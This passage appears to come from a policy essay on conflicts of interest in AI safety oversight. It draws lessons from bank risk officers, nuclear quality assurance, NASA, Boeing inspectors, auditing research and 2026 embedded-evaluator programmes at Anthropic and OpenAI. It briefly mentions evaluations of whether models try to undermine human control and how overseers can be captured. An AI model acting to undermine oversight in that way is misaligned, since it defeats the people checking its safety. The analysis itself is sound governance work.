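Each of the first four decisions is a separate event with a date, and someone else can make it, so the company can record who recused themselves and who took over. These decisions also cover the favours a suspicious outsider would think of first, so the arrangement may look thorough.

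Drafting the framework is different because nearly every part of it affects her husband's work. A lower threshold for hacking ability, a longer testing period or a stricter definition of a successful test could each delay his next launch. Suppose the framework has 20 provisions and 16 of them affect the cost or timing of a release. If she recuses herself from those 16, she is left with four, perhaps on staff training and the format of reports, and the company loses the expertise it hired her for. If she recuses herself from only the two or three most sensitive provisions, she still has a conflict of interest in the other 13 or 14.

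Her influence also outlasts any one decision. She may recuse herself when the company applies the framework to her husband's product, but her colleagues will still use her definitions. If a phrase is unclear, they will probably ask her what it means.

The husband cannot recuse himself from the framework's effects either while he runs product, because his teams have to plan around it. He can refuse to comment on drafts, but his wife already knows which provisions would cause him trouble.

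The company would do better to change her role. She could advise on drafts in writing while someone without a tie to the head of product chooses the thresholds and signs the final version. The board could read her advice beside that person's reasons. A similar side-by-side comparison helped people discount biased advice in the 2011 experiments. If she is the only person who can write the framework, the board should at least pay an independent expert who hasn't seen her thresholds to propose their own, and ask her to explain every large difference.

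## Can reporting lines and job protection make an internal overseer independent?

Reporting lines and job protection can stop an executive from punishing an overseer who brings bad news. They help much less when the overseer likes the executive or shares his views, and they achieve little if nobody acts on her reports. Banks, nuclear plants, NASA and Boeing have all tried to protect people who check the work of the organisation that pays them, with mixed results.

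To judge any such arrangement, we need to know who appoints the overseer, sets her pay, promotes her, can dismiss her and hears her objections. Companies often change only who hears her objections. If a head of safety briefs the board every month but the chief executive decides her bonus, she can still lose money by complaining to the board.

In the earlier calculation of the incentive to stay silent, a stranger whom the executive could punish had as much reason to hide a bad report as the executive's close associate did. If the board takes over decisions about pay and dismissal, the stranger no longer gains by staying silent, but the associate still does because she benefits from the executive's favours and friendship. Job protection therefore works best when someone other than the executive also chooses the overseer.

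### Chief risk officers in banks

A chief risk officer oversees risk across a whole bank. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires this officer at the largest US banks to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. It also requires the bank to keep her pay and incentives consistent with an objective assessment of the risks the bank takes. The same requirements apply to smaller banks with assets of $50 billion to $100 billion.

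Each half of the double reporting line makes up for a weakness in the other. If the officer reported only to the board, the chief executive would have little reason to include her in planning, and she might not hear about a risky new business until after it had started. Without a line to the board, she would have to go through the chief executive to report a concern about him.

These clauses do not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. Another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said in its 2014 guidelines for large national banks that the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive.

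A dispute at the British bank HBOS shows why protection against dismissal matters. Paul Moore, the bank's head of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004. In 2009, after the bank had been rescued, he told a parliamentary committee that the chief executive had dismissed him for warning about the bank's sales culture and replaced him with someone who had never worked in risk management. HBOS denied this, and KPMG, the accounting firm it had hired to investigate, found no merit in his claims. Whoever was right, a review after a dismissal comes too late to keep the officer in place, and outsiders may doubt its findings if the bank chose the investigator.

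Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, tested whether strong risk officers reduce risk. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about each company into an index of how strong and independent its risk function was. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

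The researchers measured the danger of large losses by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which averaged 4.7%. Within the same bank over time, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a drop about 13% smaller, or roughly 4.1% instead of 4.7%. When the comparison also included differences between banks, the drop was about 5% smaller. Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

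By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so just having one can hardly explain why some banks did better than others. Differences in the officer's standing are a more plausible explanation. The officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records. In 69% of all the records, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

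The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. As in the research on co-opted boards, comparing the same bank across years cannot rule out that managers became more cautious, which might lead them to cut risks and promote the risk officer in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result. Banks with strong risk functions also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for a more complicated effect of bank size.

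The index also leaves out who appointed the officer and who could dismiss her. It is good evidence that an overseer should have senior rank and report to a knowledgeable committee, but weak evidence about whether a friend of the chief executive would do worse in the job.

### Independence from cost and schedule

US nuclear rules are more specific about the pressure an overseer needs protection from. Companies that build or run nuclear power plants must have a quality assurance programme to check that safety-related work is done correctly. Appendix B of the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations gives the checkers the authority to identify problems, propose solutions and confirm that they are carried out. The checkers must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

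A quality inspector can be independent even if the plant owner pays her and she knows everyone on the site, as long as her managers can protect her from budget and deadline pressure. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to have release testers report to someone who has no launch date to meet.

Appendix B also requires someone other than the person who did the work to inspect it, and it provides for "hold points", stages beyond which work cannot continue until a designated inspector agrees. A hold point would at least require a safety officer to sign off on a release. If she instead had five days to object, her silence would count as consent, and silence is the easiest choice for an overseer who does not want to upset a friend.

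These rules did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant's owner concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety and that its quality assurance staff had failed to catch the problem. Inspectors who have all the independence the rules require may still accept the assumptions of the people around them.

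The nuclear rules may soon become more flexible. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would let some applicants choose a streamlined alternative to Appendix B. The requirements for each component would depend on its importance to safety. The public had until 31 August to comment (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

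AI developers could also reserve their most independent and expensive reviews for models that might be near a dangerous threshold. But if the head of product decides which models those are, he can avoid the strict review by classifying his model as routine.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigation board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Programme managers controlled the budget, the schedule and waivers of technical requirements, and safety staff depended on the programme for money.

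In August 2003 the board called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This was a bigger change than adding a safety adviser, because it took these decisions away from the managers who had a launch date to meet.

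NASA first gave the job to individual engineers under its chief engineer, each with authority over one technical subject. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon replaced this system with one that ran through the engineering leaders of its field centres. Engineering, safety and medical staff each got a chain of command separate from the programme's, and could use it to take a disagreement as far as the administrator.

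The new system was tested publicly in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight since the accident. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Griffin heard their reasons and decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely in July.

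NASA's decision process was far better than in 2003. Two senior officials recorded their objections and kept their posts, and NASA later promoted one of them. Griffin publicly took responsibility for overruling them. The safe return does not show that he was right, since a launch can be too risky and still succeed. But the final decision still belonged to someone with a deadline for finishing the space station. An AI developer whose chief executive can overrule the safety lead would have the same problem, even if it copied the rest of NASA's system.

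### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to fully review every new Boeing aircraft, so Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Boeing pays these "unit members", but they are supposed to protect the public. This makes them the closest parallel to safety staff at an AI developer, with the large difference that a regulator backs them.

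Warnings about pressure on unit members go back many years. About a third of staff in Boeing's safety unit were concerned about interference in a 2016 internal review, while the company was developing the 737 Max, according to Stars and Stripes. Two of the new aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. Critics in Congress accused managers of unduly pressuring employees to approve work for the FAA, according to Fortune (2024). In 2020 the FAA proposed fines against Boeing, alleging that at least four managers in South Carolina had pressured or interfered with unit members, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020).

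A reform law that Congress passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve new unit members, let members speak directly to the agency, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. Boeing continued to employ and pay the members.

The FAA surveyed unit members between May and July 2021, after the law had passed. Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. This figure should be treated with caution because it represents only about 11 people out of the 32 surveyed, according to The Tico Times. Some of them described managers "shopping" for a cooperative inspector. Managers can do this without appointing a friend or threatening anyone, as long as they know which inspectors are lenient and have some say in who gets the work. An AI developer could prevent this by having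 someone outside the product teams assign evaluators to models.

An expert panel created under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising unit members' reporting lines, but that some remained, especially in decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed first. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

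The FAA was also slow to deal with complaints. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT OIG, 2024) found that the FAA had closed only 14 of 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported. Those 14 took 335 days on average, more than four times the 75 days that the FAA's policy allowed for its review. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. At an AI developer, the model in dispute might be obsolete by then, so complaints from safety staff need a deadline that falls before the release.

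By the time of that audit, the FAA had resumed issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 Max and 787. FAA managers told DOT OIG that pressure was most likely at this inspection because it was the last step before delivery. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft for inspection at any time, which could leave its own inspectors too little time before the delivery date. The FAA began to require advance scheduling, which removed much of the pressure without changing who paid whom. AI developers could similarly require that a finished model reach its testers a fixed number of weeks before anyone sets a launch date.

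Some FAA managers wanted to return the job to Boeing without knowing about the open allegations, even though the FAA had put the relevant teams under the same management in 2023. The inspector general recommended specific criteria for Boeing to meet before getting the job back. The Senate Commerce Committee pointed out in a letter that the FAA planned to adopt these criteria six months after its deadline for deciding whether to continue Boeing's authority.

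In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing again, this time about $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 Max so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the unit member thought the plane did not meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. This lets the FAA check whether Boeing's inspectors find as many faults as its own.

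The table compares these overseers with the head of an internal audit team.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who hears objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer at a large US bank | The bank, with board approval under the 2014 guidelines | The bank | The bank, with the same approval | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Quality assurance staff at a US nuclear plant | The plant's owner or a contractor | The owner or contractor | The owner or contractor | Managers with enough independence from cost and schedule |
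| NASA's technical authorities | NASA, outside the programme | NASA, outside the programme's budget | NASA, outside the programme | Senior engineers and safety officials, up to the administrator |
| Boeing's unit members | Boeing, with FAA approval of new members | Boeing | Boeing | The unit's managers and the FAA |
| Head of internal audit | The company, with board approval | The company | The company, with board approval | The board |

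### Internal audit at an AI developer

Schuett recommends that AI developers have an internal audit team, whose head would tell the board how far to trust the methods the chief risk officer uses to estimate risks. In most cases the team would not test models itself. The board would still have a second source of information, which the directors in the earlier story of the 46% test score lacked.

The audit team could look for dangers nobody had tested for, or sit in on discussions of test results and challenge hopeful interpretations. It could also check whether a company follows its safety framework. Schuett points out that where a framework promises a pause if precautions are inadequate, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the precautions are adequate. They may tick every box without taking the exercise seriously. Auditors could detect this by attending meetings, interviewing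 staff and reading documents.

Internal auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who worries about a model may be unwilling to tell her manager, and telling a journalist could expose dangerous technical details. An auditor works inside the company but outside her chain of command, so she can tell the auditor everything and the board can act on it.

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and describes staying independent as a continuing struggle. Auditors' career plans can give managers influence without any threats. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers, so auditors may later work for the people they audit. In a 2015 study, the accounting researcher Margaret Christ and colleagues found that companies that used internal audit this way had less reliable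 financial reporting, although other controls could offset the effect.

For this reason, Schuett recommends combining internal audit with outside checks. The case for internal audit is still strong because it costs little compared with training a model and gives directors questions they would not have thought to ask, though it would help least at a company whose board does not want to know the answers.

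### Protecting a safety lead's job

A developer could apply these lessons by requiring the board's consent to appoint or dismiss its head of safety or framework officer, giving that person a fixed term, keeping that person's pay independent of releases, and giving more than one person the authority to halt a release.

Requiring directors' consent to dismiss the safety lead protects her most when those directors do not work for the company and did not get their seats through the chief executive. They should hear from her in private before they decide, and record their reasons. Large cuts to her staff, computing power or access to models should need the same consent, because an executive could otherwise use them to make her resign without formally dismissing her.

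Even a legal duty to give reasons can fail if nobody enforces it. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice, including the one at the Department of Transportation, whose office had examined the FAA's oversight of Boeing. A judge later ruled that eight of them, who had sued, had been dismissed unlawfully, but did not reinstate them. A contract would protect a safety lead better if it entitled her to several years' pay when the company dismissed her without the required notice and reasons, since she could enforce it herself.

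A fixed term protects an overseer only if it is long and the executive does not control its renewal. With a one-year term, like those on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an overseer who wants to stay has to think about renewal almost at once. A single four-year term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct or incompetence, would remove that worry. It would also make the initial choice of overseer more important, because a bad appointment would be harder to undo and an executive's friend would be as well protected as any other overseer.

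Pay can influence an overseer even when nobody intends it to. For example, a developer might pay all its senior staff a $100,000 bonus if a new model goes on sale by the end of December. If the safety lead wants two more weeks of tests in the middle of the month, she would lose her whole bonus over a delay that would cost the company very little over the life of the model. The board could instead pay her a fixed salary, or a bonus that depends on the quality of her team's work and not on what the tests find.

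When several people can each halt a release, capturing all of them is harder than capturing one. If one overseer has a 40% chance of stopping a dangerous release, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three overseers who judge independently will stop it (1 − 0.6³). But if all three depend on the same executive or follow one another's lead, the chance may stay close to 40%. Having different people appoint the overseers helps much more than adding overseers.

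Giving more people a veto also means more false alarms. If each of the three has a 5% chance of halting a safe release, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will. The delay is modest if one person acting alone can impose only a short pause. With a two-week limit, false alarms would delay ten safe releases by about three weeks in total, compared with one week if only one person had the power. The board committee could then decide whether to extend a pause. Each overseer should also have to sign off on the release, or each may assume that another has checked it properly.

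### What independence costs

The most obvious drawback of internal audit is delay. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods. Fixing them could have taken further weeks or months. In that time, a developer in a close race may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Rushing can also be expensive. Schuett mentions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Such losses give companies a reason to test for faults that customers will notice. Executives are most likely to resist delays over dangers that would mainly hurt other people, and those are the delays an independent overseer most needs the power to impose.

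Independent overseers can also lack expertise. Schuett notes that few people know both AI and internal audit, and suggests that developers train auditors in AI and AI specialists in audit. An expert who leaves research to become a full-time overseer may fall behind within a year or two, because methods change quickly. A developer could let her do research part-time on a team whose models she does not review.

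The most damaging drawback may be that engineers stop telling the overseer things. Schuett expects some staff to find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and to oppose them if they fear that an audit will expose flaws in their work. An engineer who would mention a strange test result to a colleague over lunch may hesitate if the listener can delay the launch and reports to the board. The theory of friendly boards predicts that a chief executive will hold back information for similar reasons. Protecting the overseer from executives does not solve this problem and could make it worse, since an overseer who doesn't need the goodwill of colleagues may lose it.

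Overseers depend less on people volunteering information if they have direct access to test results, experiment logs and internal messages about safety. But these records won't show tests that nobody ran or doubts that nobody wrote down. To learn about those, an overseer has to spend time with the researchers, understand their work and sometimes help with it. She can work alongside them every day and still have directors decide her pay and career. Under NASA's later system, engineers similarly worked on a programme but could take their objections to someone outside it.

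## Do outside auditors, embedded evaluators and laws solve the problem?

Outside auditors can report much more honestly if the company they examine neither chooses nor pays them, and if someone re-checks their work. The best evidence comes from pollution auditing in India. The arrangements AI developers have made since September 2026 don't meet that standard, because the developers still choose their evaluators and control much of what those evaluators see. Existing laws protect some employees who report a danger, but they put few limits on whom an executive may appoint to a safety role.

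### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. The factory normally hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

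This system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices factories paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

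The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a reformed system.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced visits to repeat 20% of readings |
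| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the ordinary system, many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. The reformed system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

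Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more honest reporting under the reformed one, where the firm's income did not depend on the factory. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Which part of the reform worked?

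The separate effects of the four reforms can't be determined from the experiment, because every factory in the reformed group got all four. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, with only about 30 factories in each. Paying auditors for accuracy is a partial exception, since it began in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reports further, but this evidence did not come from random assignment.

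They also had reasons to think the parts depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone re-checks a few readings. If nobody re-checks the readings, a factory can secretly pay an auditor on top of the official fee. And if the official fee is too low, a randomly chosen auditor can't afford to do the work. A developer that copied only one part, such as paying evaluators from a central fund, might gain very little.

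The re-checks could deter cheating without covering most of the work. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that someone re-checks at least one is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

A model evaluation is harder to re-check than a pollution test. If two people sample the same waste pipe a few days apart and get very different results, that suggests one of them made a mistake or lied. But two teams looking for a hidden capability in a model may honestly disagree because one tried harder or had a better idea. A second team can repeat the tests in the original report, but it has to do its own search to find what the first team missed.

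The auditors in Gujarat could also take their own samples, but an outside evaluator of an AI developer often depends on the developer's staff for test records, explanations and access to models. If the safety officer who arranges this access is a close friend of the chief executive, the evaluator may start with a biased selection of material. The choice of insiders therefore still matters when a developer has outside evaluators.

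Finally, the reform relied on a regulator that could punish factories. An honest report on an AI model may change nothing if only the executives who wanted the release can act on it.

### A proposal for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff, so they could examine an affiliated appointee's decisions as well as the model she approved.

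Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which is roughly the best current practice, for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for some years auditors would still have to trust insiders to some extent.

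The board would get full audit reports, and the public would get shortened or redacted versions. Full reports would help the directors in the earlier story, who heard about the 46% test score only from the chief executive's friend.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. It also recommends research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body using government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

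The proposal's authorship shows how small this field is. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models for developers and could gain from a larger market for audits. Lead author Miles Brundage used to run a team at OpenAI. According to the paper, not every author endorses every claim in it.

### Rules borrowed from accounting

Accounting rules also limit what else auditors may sell to a client and how much of their income may come from one client. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, bars auditors from selling bookkeeping and certain other services to the listed companies they audit. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row.

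A 15% limit would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. A specialist firm would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below it, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The limit would also favour large consultancies over small specialists. Accenture, whose annual revenue is about $70 billion, could earn billions from one AI developer and remain well below the limit. A rule against selling other services would be more relevant to Accenture, as its dealings with Anthropic show.

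Many of the people who best understand how a developer tests its models have worked there and may still own shares in it. A former Anthropic tester who joins an outside auditor and keeps her shares has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, and may have a reason to be too hard on a rival. The auditor could remove this financial interest by requiring her to sell her shares once she is free to. Until then, it could assign her to work that does not affect Anthropic or its close competitors, though this might leave her with little to do.

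### When auditors join their clients

Sarbanes-Oxley also has a cooling-off rule. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior accounting officer worked for that firm on the company's audit within the previous year. Auditors can still take these jobs, but the audit firm then loses the client and the company has to find a new auditor.

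Some evidence suggests that such moves affect audits. In 2004 the accounting researchers Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found that companies whose officers or directors included a former partner of their audit firm had larger unexplained adjustments in their accounts, a possible sign of managed earnings. In 2005 Clive Lennox reported that companies whose executives had links to the audit firm were more likely to receive a clean audit opinion. But another study that year, by Marshall Geiger and colleagues, found little sign that companies reported less reliable earnings after hiring executives from their auditors.

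Studies of credit rating analysts are more relevant to the worry about AI evaluators because they measure how people behave before changing jobs. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that analysts gave more generous ratings to their future employers shortly before moving there. But Elisabeth Kempf found in a 2020 study of analysts who rated complex securities that those who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their peers. The hope of a better job can encourage good work if employers want skill and leniency if they want favours, and an AI developer may want both.

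If an evaluator spent six months assessing a developer and then became its framework officer, a rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would bar her old organisation from assessing that developer for a year. This would discourage developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with jobs, but it could also rule out one of the very few organisations competent to do the assessment. A personal waiting period would reduce the supply of evaluation less, because it would restrict only the person who moved.

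Neither version would prevent an executive from appointing an old friend who had never worked as an evaluator.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Dario Amodei promised such access at Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control.

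Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

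On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

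According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR also prevents its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, so an evaluator could hear about a tester's doubts directly, even if the framework officer left them out of her report.

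Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

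Building trust before sharing secrets is reasonable, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, much as an employee who wants a promotion does. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to move up and letting someone outside the company decide whether the evaluator has done it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is a difficult case by this standard. Anthropic had named it in September as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint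 business group since December 2025. Their partnership helps Accenture sell services built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic and to want customers to trust Claude. It does not meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

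### OpenAI's narrower start

On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, each with its own scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Some information is off limits, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
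| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | It needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months, with restricted access to staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
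| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers can at least learn what the evaluators could not examine.

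Assessors' access to people is more limited. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

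According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it most restricts the reporting of doubts that nobody has written down, which are the easiest thing for an affiliated safety officer to leave out.

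Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a first step but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the largest gap for conflicts of interest, because an evaluator may find that a model behaves badly without learning that a conflicted officer knew about the behaviour and approved the release.

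Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones disclosed that it has a conflict of interest too, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A developer has a legitimate reason to vet people who will see its secrets. But it can also use this power to exclude its most persistent critics, and outsiders may never find out why someone was missing from a team.

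Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less, whichever account of the firings is correct.

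### Ties between evaluators and developers

Money is the easiest of these ties to remove. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* discloses that developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. As with the central fund in Gujarat, the company being examined does not pay the examiner.

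METR still depends on developers for access, and an evaluator cannot do its most valuable work without it. The threat of losing access could therefore influence an evaluator as much as a fee would. The factories in Gujarat could not make this threat because they had to accept the auditors assigned to them.

METR's record so far suggests that it will criticise a developer anyway. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the survey evidence behind it. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. This one case shows that public criticism need not end an evaluator's relationship with a developer, but it can't show what would happen if METR's findings threatened an important launch.

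Careers also connect evaluators with developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could push for safety more effectively from outside. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the companies whose models METR assesses.

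The two organisations have been separate for almost three years. There is no evidence that this history has affected METR's work, but the connection would still belong in a register of interests.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is more commercial. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the assessment looks much like contract work, since it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. Such work may well make models safer, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI is a poor choice to judge whether OpenAI's executives have been careful enough.

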